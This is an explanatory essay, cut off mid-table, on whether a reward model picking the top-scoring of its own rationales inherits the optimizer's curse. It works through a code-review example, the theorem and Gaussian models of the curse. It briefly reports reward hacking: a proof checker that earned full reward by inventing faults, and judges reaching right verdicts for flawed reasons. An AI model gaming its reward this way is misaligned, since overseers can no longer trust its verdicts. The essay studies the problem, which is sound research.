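# Does a reward model choosing among its own rationales inherit the optimizer's curse?

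## What does it mean for a reward model to choose among its own rationales?

A reward model is a model that scores or ranks the answers of another model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, need such scores in huge numbers, because a model in training produces far more answers than people could read. The usual recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out in steps. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and human annotators mark the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model $r$ to many such pairs, on the assumption that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ with probability

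$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give one half; a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Finally a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

A classic reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, without reasons. That number can reflect accidents of the data. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset happen to be long, the model is likely to favor long answers.

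A generative reward model reads a prompt and an answer, writes an analysis in ordinary language, and then derives a score from that analysis. The analysis is a rationale (papers also use "critique", "analysis" and "judgment"), and the score or preference at its end is the verdict. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark"; answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. According to the rationale, B has more detail but gives three species when the user asked for two, and the verdict is for A. A verdict can also be a score for a single answer, often from 1 to 10. Some researchers use the word "generative" more broadly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes models whose preference comes directly from the probabilities of the possible verdicts, with no analysis.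 Those models have no rationales to choose among, so the question doesn't apply to them.

### Eight analyses of one patch

Code review is an everyday example. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's code. Such reviewers are useful but still miss bugs. The best one in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had found before a change was merged, and 64.2% of those that humans found only later.

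Suppose a programmer asks a coding model for a function that returns the last $k$ lines of a log file. The model's patch reads the file into a list and returns `lines[-k:]`, which in Python means "everything from the $k$-th line before the end". This works when $k$ is positive, but when $k$ is zero, Python treats minus zero as zero, starts from the top and returns the entire file instead of no lines. A reviewing model then writes eight analyses of the patch, and the pipeline keeps one.

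A reward model can write eight different rationales for the same patch because language models generate text with some randomness. The model writes one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. An early draw can set the direction of the whole analysis. For example, an analysis that opens with how the function handles files may never consider unusual inputs. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software should always take the most likely piece, but *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that models at temperature zero still changed some verdicts on identical inputs, especially on close calls. The suspected causes are rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group and route requests. It is therefore reasonable to treat a judgment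 as a random draw, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) does. In that paper, two small OpenAI models comparing closely matched answers departed from their own majority verdict 13.6% of the time on average.

The analyses can differ in their findings as well as their conclusions. *SWR-Bench* (2025) ran one model five times over the same code changes, and only 27 of the real defects turned up in all five runs. By contrast, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a classic reward model gives the same answer the same score nearly every time, so a second sample adds next to nothing.

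Here are eight analyses the reviewing model might write about the log-file patch, with invented numbers. The soundness score comes from a selector, which is whatever scores the rationales so that the pipeline can keep one. The last column is the grade an expert would give each analysis after checking the code.

| Rationale | Main point | Verdict on the patch (1–10) | Stated confidence | Selector's soundness score | Expert's grade |
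|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary requests return the right lines; no fault | 9 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | A request for zero lines returns the whole file | 3 | 85% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | The function leaves the file open (false) | 3 | 99% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Clear names and a helpful comment | 9 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | The function loads the whole file, which is slow for big logs | 7 | 70% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
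| 6 | A request for zero lines returns the whole file; accented letters crash the function (false) | 3 | 75% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | No fault | 8 | 85% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | A request for zero lines works correctly (false) | 10 | 95% | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Instead of keeping one analysis, the pipeline could pool all eight by averaging their scores or taking a vote. In this example, a vote would accept the buggy patch, since five of the eight analyses give it 7 or more. Selection allows a single good analysis to override a mediocre majority, provided the selector recognizes it.

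### What the selector's score may measure

The instruction "keep the one with the highest score" is incomplete because the score could measure the quality of the patch, confidence in the verdict or the soundness of the analysis. With the numbers above, each measure gives a different winner.

If the criterion is the quality of the judged answer, a careless pipeline might keep the analysis with the highest score, since the verdicts already score the patch. That is rationale 8, which gives a perfect 10 and makes a false statement about the case that fails. When several analyses score the same answer, the highest score comes from the most lenient one, and leniency doesn't indicate care. The lowest score comes from the harshest analysis, which can be useful if someone then checks its complaints. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the lowest scores that a mathematical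 proof receives and accepts them only when further checks confirm the faults.

Confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right, in this case that 3 out of 10 is the right mark. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) compare several ways to measure it in *VERDI*. One can read off the probability the model gave to the words of its verdict, ask it for a figure from 0 to 100, or sample repeatedly and count how often the verdicts agree. Their own method checks the analysis for steps that contradict the conclusion. They argue that the probability of the words reflects fluency, which can differ from how well the evidence supports the verdict. In the table, rationale 3 has the highest confidence, at 99%, and its only complaint is false.

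A rationale is sound if the faults it lists are real, are the ones that matter, and justify the verdict. Rationales 2 and 3 both give the patch 3 out of 10, which is fair for a function with this bug, but only rationale 2 correctly describes the bug. A programmer who trusted rationale 3 would look for an open file that doesn't exist.

Real models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product named "Tips". Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, picked the same winner as the human expert. The analysis by o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons, including the broken length limit and the missing product name. The analysis by o3-mini matched none of them. It credited the winning answer for its emoji and for a heading that promised fewer than 100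 characters, but it didn't count the characters.

A reward model can easily reach the right verdict for bad reasons, mostly because it has so few verdicts to choose from. A model that must name the better of two answers is right half the time by guessing, whereas a wrong derivation in mathematics seldom gives the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and puts the share of correct preferences with flawed critiques at 20–30%, even for leading models. Training can also teach a model to give bad reasons for right verdicts. Shao and colleagues noticed that their proof checker could earn full reward while inventing faults in a flawed proof, as long as its score matched the experts' score.

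The inflated scores at issue here measure confidence or soundness, so they make a rationale look more trustworthy than it is. An inflated score for the patch would instead make the code look better than it is.

### Who does the scoring, and what follows from it

The selector can be the same model that wrote the rationales, so nobody has to build a new one. Shao and colleagues ended up with one model that both checks proofs and grades the checks. But a model that overlooked the zero-line case while writing may overlook it again while grading.

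The main alternative is to train a second model to choose among the rationales. What it learns to measure depends on the labels in its training data. Liu and colleagues train a "meta" reward model to recognize correct critiques, but they label a critique correct if its scores agree with the known right answer. This teaches the model to predict right verdicts, so nothing in its training would favor rationale 2 over rationale 3. Shao and colleagues instead had mathematicians grade the analyses themselves, which is much closer to measuring soundness but much more expensive.

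The selector can also be a person. An engineer could read all eight analyses and pick one, but reading the patch itself might be faster. It is more realistic to have people select only in disputed cases.

Once the pipeline has its winner, three uses are common, and they don't suffer equally from an inflated score.

The verdict may become a training reward, in which case the coding model learns from the 3 out of 10 its patch received. The selector's score of 0.8 is used only to choose which analysis supplies that verdict, so adding 0.2 to all eight scores would leave the reward unchanged. Inflating the scores without changing the choice therefore does no harm, but choosing a bad analysis does, because the coding model then learns from the wrong verdict.

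The text may instead go to a human overseer, in which case its content matters. An engineer who read rationale 6 would spend some time on accented letters before finding the real bug. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a reward model for training and a reviewer for people need different designs. Oversensitivity is acceptable in training, but people stop using a reviewer that raises false alarms. They also warn that teams may trust a reviewer too much and take a clean review as a guarantee. Printing the winning score next to the text could well encourage that, if readers take 0.8 at face value.

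The third use is a gate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that in an automated pipeline, a model's judgment "may trigger or block downstream actions". Imagine a rule that acts on the winning rationale without human review whenever its score exceeds 0.7. Rationale 6 passes with 0.8, but the expert graded it 0.6, so it should have gone to a person. Inflation does the most direct harm in this use because the outcome depends on the size of the score.

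### Notation and the three questions

For one answer, let the reward model write $n$ rationales, numbered from 1 to $n$. The selector gives rationale $i$ the score $s_i$. Its true reliability is $q_i$: how sound it is, or how likely its verdict is to be right, by some standard independent of the selector. For the patch that standard was an expert's grade; for a benchmark it might be a list of human reasons or a known correct verdict. The two numbers must measure the same thing on the same scale before anyone can subtract one from the other. The chosen rationale is the one with the highest score,

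$$i^* = \arg\max_i s_i,$$

so $s_{i^*}$ is the winning score and $q_{i^*}$ is the true reliability of the rationale that won. In the table $n = 8$, $i^* = 6$, $s_{i^*} = 0.8$ and $q_{i^*} = 0.6$.

The winning score's average overstatement is $E[s_{i^*} - q_{i^*}]$, where $E$ is the average over many cases. On this one patch the gap is 0.2. The selector's eight scores and the expert's eight grades both average 0.3, so the selector doesn't score too high overall. Its errors just happened to favor the winner. One patch doesn't establish a pattern, since the error on the next might go the other way. The optimizer's curse is the result that the highest of several unbiased noisy estimates is, on average, too high.

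**Is the chosen rationale still better than a random one?** The answer depends on whether $E[q_{i^*}]$ exceeds the average reliability of all $n$ rationales, not on the winning score. Rationale 6 has a true reliability of 0.6 against an average of 0.3, so selection doubled the expected reliability compared with a random pick, even though the winning score overstated it. Rationale 2 was even more reliable but wasn't chosen.

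Increasing $n$ from 8 to 64 analyses makes the set more likely to include an excellent one, but also more likely to include one that is bad in a way the selector fails to detect. Adding samples to the same set can never lower the winning score if the earlier scores don't change, but the winner's true reliability may rise, level off or fall. Overoptimization occurs when reliability falls while the score keeps rising.

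Answering yes to one of these questions tells us little about the others. A selector that ranks rationales perfectly but scores each one 0.2 too high always inflates the winner's score, yet it still picks the best analysis, and more samples still help. If the scores are pure noise around the right average, the inflation grows with $n$ while the choice stays as good as a random draw. A selector that favors long, confident prose could do worse than random, and more samples could make its choices worse still. A selector that gives every rationale the same accurate average, 0.3 in the case of the patch, has no inflation but doesn't help in choosing.

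## What is the optimizer's curse, and how large is it?

Decision analysts estimate what each of a client's options is worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who repeatedly follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average, and they named this effect the optimizer's curse.

An option's true value here means the figure the analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000 when a complete one would cost millions, so its estimate contains some error. The optimizer's curse describes how choosing an option based on such estimates affects the error in the chosen option's estimate.

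### The theorem and its proof

The notation for rationales carries over to options of any kind, with $q_i$ as the true value of option $i$ and $s_i$ as its estimate. Suppose that every estimate is unbiased:

$$E[s_i \mid q_1, \dots, q_n] = q_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In words, if the true values stay fixed and the analysts repeat their work many times, the estimates for each option average out to its true value. The theorem is that the winner's estimate is nevertheless too high on average, or at best exactly right:

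$$E[s_{i^*} - q_{i^*}] \ge 0.$$

Ben-Haim (2019) gives a few-line proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let $b$ be the truly best option, which the decision maker doesn't know.

1. $s_{i^*} \ge s_b$, because $i^*$ has the highest estimate.
2. $q_{i^*} \le q_b$, because $b$ has the highest true value.
3. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $s_{i^*} - q_{i^*} \ge s_b - q_b$.

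So the winner's error is always at least as large as the error of $b$, the truly best option. In the log-file example, the winning analysis had an error of +0.2 and the best analysis had an error of −0.3. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error of $b$ averages zero. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more.

The argument doesn't require bell-shaped errors, independent errors or equally accurate estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) states that the average disappointment is zero only if the truly best option is certain to be chosen, and is positive otherwise.

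Every estimate can be right on average while the chosen one is too high on average, because the errors help determine which option is chosen. An option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high. If the estimate happens to be too low, the option is more likely to be rejected, and nobody will then compare the estimate with the true value.

Averaging over many decisions doesn't remove this bias. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes a version with many separate decisions, each between two options. If an analyst takes the option that looks better each time and averages the winning estimates, the average is too high. The errors don't cancel, even over a thousand decisions, because they tend to be overestimates.

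### What "unbiased" means here

An "unbiased" estimate is right on average *given the truth*. Someone looking at a high score would like to know whether it is right on average *given the estimate*, which unbiasedness doesn't guarantee.

Suppose an examiner marks essays from 1 to 10, and an essay's true mark is what a panel with unlimited time would give it. True marks average 6, and nearly all lie between 5 and 7. The examiner's marks often miss the true mark by a point or so, and are as likely to be too high as too low. This examiner is unbiased, so if an essay had a true mark of 8, the examiner's marks for it would average 8 over many readings.

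But this pile contains almost no such essays. When the examiner gives an 8, the essay is almost certainly worth 6 or 7 and was marked too high by chance. With the figures below, essays that receive an 8 are worth 6.4 on average. Both statements are true of the same examiner, but only the second helps someone who knows the mark and wants to estimate the quality.

Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment under the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. When choosing, the decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values, so the useful estimates are those that are right on average given what is known. Smith and Winkler therefore propose a Bayesian adjustment that lowers high estimates.

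### How large the effect is

In the simplest case, all the options are worth the same. The estimates then differ only because of noise, and the option with the highest error wins. With three options, that error is negative only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight if the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

Smith and Winkler calculated how much the winner's estimate is too high on average when errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). They give the result in standard deviations of the noise, a measure of its spread. About two thirds of normal errors are smaller than one standard deviation. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. A textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about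 2 for 30 options.

So the effect is already substantial with two or three options, and it grows more and more slowly after that. These figures are the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, written $k_n$ from here on. People sometimes approximate $k_n$ by $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, but Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this works only for large $n$. For four options, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

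Smith and Winkler call equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case". If one option is clearly better than the rest, it will usually be chosen for its true value, and its own error averages zero. To show this, they increased the separation $\Delta$ between three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, again with noise of one standard deviation.

The figures the journal printed for this case are wrong and greatly understate the curse. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed an error in their simulation.

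| Separation $\Delta$ | Overstatement as printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old numbers are still in circulation. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, reproduce the original figure.

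The correction doesn't explain what went wrong in the simulation, but the printed numbers are what one gets by subtracting the true value of the best option, rather than of the chosen option, from the highest estimate. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages about 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, which gives the printed 0.22. But the decision maker sometimes chooses a worse option, so the chosen option is worth only about 0.68 on average, which gives the corrected 0.54.

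Even in the corrected figures, the overstatement fades once the options differ by two or three times the noise. Differences much smaller than the noise barely reduce it. When the options differ by 0.4 times the noise, more than 90% of the overstatement remains.

Errors that the options share also reduce the effect. If analysts compare several ways to develop one oil field, each estimate may depend on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. A guess that is too high raises all the estimates and gives none of them an advantage.

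Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1 point. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. The winning estimate is then 1 point too high in those cases and 1 point too low in the rest, an average overstatement of half a point. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, so the winning estimate is always 1 point too high.

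In the middle case, the overstatement averages zero, but each estimate is still wrong by a full point, and comparing the two options doesn't reveal the error.

### A model with both quality and noise

In most real choices the options differ in quality and the scores contain noise. A model with two levels handles both. At the first level, true values vary around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $t$. At the second, each score equals the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation $e$. Both follow normal distributions. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t^2+e^2}$, so they are more spread out than the true values. The key quantity is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences in quality:

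$$h^2 = \frac{t^2}{t^2+e^2}.$$

If $h^2$ is 1, the scores contain no noise. If it is 0, they contain nothing else.

The winner's score is the highest of $n$ normal draws, so on average it leads the mean by

$$\text{measured lead} = k_n\sqrt{t^2+e^2}.$$

How much of that lead is real? For any option, whether it wins or not, a score that is $x$ points above the mean implies a true value that is on average $h^2x$ points above the mean. Winning changes nothing here, because the other options' scores contain no further information about this option's true value once its own score is known. Therefore

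$$\text{true lead} = h^2 k_n\sqrt{t^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,k_n\sqrt{t^2+e^2}.$$

Hu and Tang prove a slightly more general version, with an added error that all the options share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an equivalent formula for the overstatement, which in the symbols used here is $k_n e\sqrt{1-h^2}$. The overstatement shrinks as real differences between the options grow. With $t=0$, it is the full $k_n e$ of the equal-value case. It falls to 71% of that if quality varies as much as the noise, and to 45% if quality varies twice as much.

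In the examiner example, suppose the true marks have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the examiner's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Then $h^2 = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, so only a fifth of the variance in the examiner's marks comes from real differences between the essays. The examiner reads 16 essays and submits the one with the highest mark for a prize. For 16 options $k_n$ is 1.766, and the examiner's marks have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.25} = 1.118$. The measured lead is $1.766 \times 1.118 = 1.97$, so the winning essay has a mark of about 7.97. The true lead is a fifth of that, 0.39, so the essay is worth about 6.39 and its mark overstates it by 1.58 points.

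| Essays read | $k_n$ | Winner's mark | Winner's true worth | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.63 | 6.13 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7.15 | 6.23 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.97 | 6.39 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.80 | 6.56 | 2.24 |

Choosing looks worthwhile in the fourth column, where the winner is always better than a random essay and improves as the pile grows. The truly best of 16 essays would be worth about 6.88 on average, so the examiner captures slightly less than half of the possible gain. Gelman makes the same point about the word "curse", since the decision can be good even though the forecast of how well it will turn out is wrong.

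The fifth column grows four times as fast as the true gain, because four fifths of any increase in the winner's mark is noise. As the pile grows from 16 essays to 100, the winner improves by only 0.17, while its mark rises from 7.97 to 8.80. A reader who saw only the marks might conclude that the competition had become much stronger.

A less accurate examiner gives a higher winning mark to an essay that is worth less, so ranking examiners by their winning marks would put the least accurate one first. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the highest-marked of 16 essays gets 8.79 on average and is worth 6.28. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it gets 7.25 and is worth 6.62.

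All this assumes that the noise is equally large for every option. If it isn't, the option with the highest estimate can be a poor choice as well as an overestimated one. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60, but each holds 45 coins. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 5 fewer coins than choosing the accurately labeled one. Noisier options are more likely to get extreme scores, so choosing by score alone favors them.

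A pass mark produces overstatement even when there is only one option. Hu and Tang calculate the effect for a candidate whose true value is one standard deviation of noise below the bar. For the examiner, that could be an essay worth 6 with a pass mark of 7. The essay passes about 16% of the time, always because the examiner read it too generously. When it passes, its mark averages 7.53, which is 1.53 points too high, even though the examiner's marks for it are unbiased over all readings.

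Hu and Tang tested this simple normal model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model proposed four new versions. The researchers picked the version with the highest accuracy on a small part of the test questions, then measured its lead over the average of the other versions on the rest. When they chose with 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead survived, depending on the language model and the task. Across nine settings and various numbers of questions, the normal model's estimate of the surviving share was off by 0.064 on average, on a scale where 1 means the whole lead was real. It tended to overestimate the share where effects had heavy tails and a few of the rewrites were disastrous.

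This is decent support for the formula, but Hu and Tang took the values they put into the model from the same data, so the check shows only that the formula has about the right shape. Someone who had to guess $t$ and $e$ in advance would predict less accurately.

### The winner's curse and other relatives

The optimizer's curse is most similar to the winner's curse in auctions. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971 to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly. Several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same tract, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's estimate is probably too high.

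Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports an experiment that Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran with business students, who bid for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' average underestimate of almost $3.

Thaler separates two meanings of "winner's curse". The winner may lose money, or the prize may merely be worth less than the winner had estimated. The second is essentially the optimizer's curse, except that in an auction many people estimate the value of one thing, while in Smith and Winkler's problem one person estimates the values of many. Bidders face an extra difficulty because they see only their own estimate and must guess how optimistic the others are, whereas someone choosing among options can see all the estimates.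 Arbuzov shows that when ten bidders each bid their own estimate, one with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all estimate too low, which happens about one time in 500.

Regression to the mean is the older and more general idea. Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, traces it to Francis Galton, who in 1886 published the heights of 205 sets of parents and their 913 adult children. The children of tall parents were on average shorter than their parents, and the children of short parents were taller. The examiner's prize essay falls back from 7.97 towards 6 in the same way. Animal and plant breeders use the same formula. Their "breeder's equation" multiplies the lead of the selected parents by $h^2$, the heritability of the trait, to predict the lead of the offspring. Smith and Winkler's theorem adds that overstatement occurs for any fixed list of options with unbiased estimates,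 even without a bell curve or a population to fall back to.

Machine learning researchers usually call the optimizer's curse regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the regressional kind comes from noise alone. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe it with a proxy score that equals the true reward plus independent noise. Their formula for the true reward at a given score matches the one for the essays, with $h^2$ in the same place.

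They also infer that if noise of this kind were the only problem, the true reward would keep rising with the score, as the essays' true worth does in the table. In their experiments, where a larger reward model stood in for human judges, the true reward first rose and then fell. So either the noise in their reward models didn't have the simple form the formula assumes, or something other than noise also contributed.

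## Does the curse apply to rationales about the same answer?

The examiner in the earlier example read 16 essays of varying quality, whereas a reward model that writes eight rationales about one patch evaluates the same code each time. Whether the optimizer's curse carries over depends on what the selector's score measures, because that determines whether the rationales have eight true values or one.

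### Eight texts or one fact

If the score measures soundness, rationales can differ in value even when they reach the same answer. In the log-file example, rationales 2 and 3 both ended with a score of 3 out of 10 for the patch, but the expert graded their reasoning 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem applies directly if the selector's scores are unbiased, so the chosen rationale is on average less sound than its score indicates. Sounder rationales also tend to get higher scores, so the chosen rationale's lead partly reflects better reasoning.

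If the score measures the quality of the patch, all the rationales share one true value, because whether the function returns the right lines doesn't depend on which rationale one reads. Each score is that value plus a different error. The curse is largest in this equal-value case. With eight rationales and independent normal errors, the winning score is too high by 1.42 standard deviations of the noise on average. Picking the highest score brings no gain to offset this, since every rationale is about the same patch.

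Confidence in a verdict is an intermediate case. If the verdict can only be "good" or "bad", the rationales with the verdict "good" are either all right or all wrong. Eight rationales therefore have at most two distinct true values, however much their reasoning differs.

### Is a calibrated model immune?

A score is calibrated if outcomes match it on average. For example, of the answers given an 80% chance of being good, 80% are good. A calibrated examiner would have given the prize essay about 6.4 instead of 8. One might object that a calibrated reward model's high scores have already been lowered in this way, so selecting the highest one wouldn't produce an overestimate.

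The objection is correct if each score is the right estimate given *all* the sampled scores:

$$E[q_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_n] = s_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Anyone who knows all the scores already knows which rationale won, so the win adds no information. The winner's score is right on average. As Ben-Haim notes, Smith and Winkler showed that choosing by such estimates avoids the curse.

But a selector that scores each rationale separately can't take the other scores into account. At best it achieves the weaker property $E[q_i \mid s_i] = s_i$, which means that each score is right on average given that score alone. Whether a rationale wins also depends on the other scores. If those scores contain information about $q_i$, the winning score can be wrong on average even though every score is calibrated.

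Suppose half of all answers are good. The model writes eight rationales for each answer, and each rationale has the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. Out of 100 answers, a single rationale is favorable for 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. A favorable verdict from a single rationale is therefore right in 40 cases out of 50, so "good, 80%" is a calibrated score.

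Now the pipeline keeps the most favorable of the eight rationales. A good answer almost always gets at least one favorable rationale, and a bad answer gets at least one with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. So out of 100 answers, all 50 good ones and about 42 of the bad ones end up with a favorable rationale. About 55% of those answers are good, but the winning score is still 80%.

| Rationales sampled | Chance that a bad answer gets a favorable one | Winning score | True chance that the answer is good |
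|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 80% | 73% |
| 4 | 59% | 80% | 63% |
| 8 | 83% | 80% | 55% |
| 16 | 97% | 80% | 51% |

The last two columns apply when the winning rationale is favorable. With 16 rationales, that happens for nearly every answer, good or bad, so a favorable winner is almost no evidence that the answer is good.

The pipeline discarded the other seven verdicts, which contained the information it needed. Each favorable verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 4, and each unfavorable one divides them by 4. If three of the eight are favorable, the odds are 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%. If five are favorable, the probability is about 94%. The winning text and its score of 80% could be the same in both cases.

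*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) offers some evidence that low-ranking opinions are worth keeping. In tests with panels of language-model judges, dropping the weaker judges often improved accuracy, but after calibration, the panel's probabilities were usually better when they were based on all the judges. Keeping only the top five increased the penalty for misplaced confidence by 19% on one benchmark and 31% on another, because disagreement from the weaker judges had helped identify difficult cases.

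The calculation seriously oversimplifies by treating each rationale as only a vote. In the log-file example, five of the eight analyses gave the patch 7 or more, which works out to a 94% probability that the patch is good, but it has a bug. The analyses may not be independent, since one model wrote them all. The calculation also ignores their reasons, which matter. Anyone can run the function with a request for zero lines, and one reproducible failure outweighs any number of analyses that found no bug. A selector that checks reasons this way is scoring soundness, and on that measure the rationales do have different true values.

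### The same scores with and without a curse

The same thing happens with scores on a continuous scale. Let the true quality $\theta$ of an answer vary between answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each rationale provides a reading $x_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise is independent and also has standard deviation 1. Half of the variance in a reading is noise, so the correct estimate from that reading alone is

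$$s_i = \frac{x_i}{2}.$$

Every score is now calibrated on its own. The highest of the eight is half the answer's true quality plus half the highest noise, which averages $0 + 1.42/2 = 0.71$. The answers' true quality averages 0, so the winning score is 0.71 too high on average, half of what the overstatement would be without calibration. With 100 rationales, the overstatement would be 1.25. The correct estimate given all eight readings is their sum divided by nine, which is the same for every rationale and so gives no reason to prefer one over another.

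In the next case, the numbers stay the same, but the score estimates each rationale's soundness. Each rationale has its own soundness $q_i$, independent of the others, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the selector halves its readings as before. The highest-scoring of the eight rationales now averages 1.01 in both score and true soundness, so the average overstatement is zero. This is because the other seven readings contain no information about this rationale's soundness.

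So the calibration objection works for soundness if the texts vary independently, and it fails for the quality of the answer. Real rationales probably fall in between, since obscure code is likely to make all eight analyses worse. If a share $\rho$ of the variance in soundness is common to all the rationales on a case, the overstatement in this model is

$$\frac{k_n\,\rho}{2\sqrt{2-\rho}}.$$

For eight rationales and a share of one half, that is 0.29.

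*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection exactly when, among candidates with the same score, being selected is uncorrelated with the outcome. The eight rationales violate this condition because a favorable rationale is more likely to be selected when the answer is bad, which is when it is misleading. If the pipeline breaks ties at random, a favorable rationale is selected about 16% of the time when the answer is good, because many of the other rationales are also favorable, and 52% of the time when the answer is bad, because few of them are.

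Their list of safe cases includes keeping the top-scoring candidates. That is correct if the other candidates' scores have no bearing on whether a candidate is good, but it doesn't cover several judgments of the same answer.

Somani and colleagues measured the problem in Microsoft's advertising system, where a model estimates how likely an ad is to be relevant and filters then remove some ads. Before filtering, the estimates differed from the observed frequencies by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points on average. Among the remaining ads, the gap was 7.8 to 8.1 points, although the model hadn't changed. In simulations with a public advertising dataset, selection shifted the average error by 6.8 to 7.7 points when the selector used information that the score lacked, and by less than 1 point when both used the same information. On a second public dataset, the shift was below 1 point in both cases.

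A test with language models is closer to the case of rationales. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the probability that a response is correct. Single responses given a probability of 80–90% were correct 92% of the time. When the researchers took the highest-scoring of 32 responses, the selected responses in that same range were correct only 78% of the time. Unlike rationales about one answer, the 32 responses could differ in whether they were correct. But they answered the same question, and their scores probably shared information about how hard it was. A score of 85% suggests an easy question if many other responses score nearly as high, but it may be a fluke on a hard question if the rest score much lower.

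Choosing the most confident rationale is safer than choosing the most favorable one. Suppose half of the analyses involve running the code and are right 90% of the time, while the rest involve only skimming it and are right 60% of the time, and the confidence given in each analysis matches its accuracy. If the pipeline picks at random among the 90% analyses, it is right 90% of the time, however many it samples. Whether an analysis involved running the code doesn't depend on whether the code is good, so selecting on it doesn't favor either verdict. The curse returns if confidence also depends on luck, for example when a misreading makes a flaw look obvious.

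### Four kinds of error

"Noise" has so far meant anything that separates a score from the truth. For rationales it is useful to split it into four parts:

$$s_i = q_i + c + p_i + f_i + u_i.$$

| Part | Name | Example for the log-file patch | Differs between rationales? | Returns when the selector rereads the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | Shared error | No analysis considers a negative number of lines, and the selector doesn't notice | No | Yes |
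| $p_i$ | Persuasive error | The false complaint about accented letters sounds convincing | Yes | Yes |
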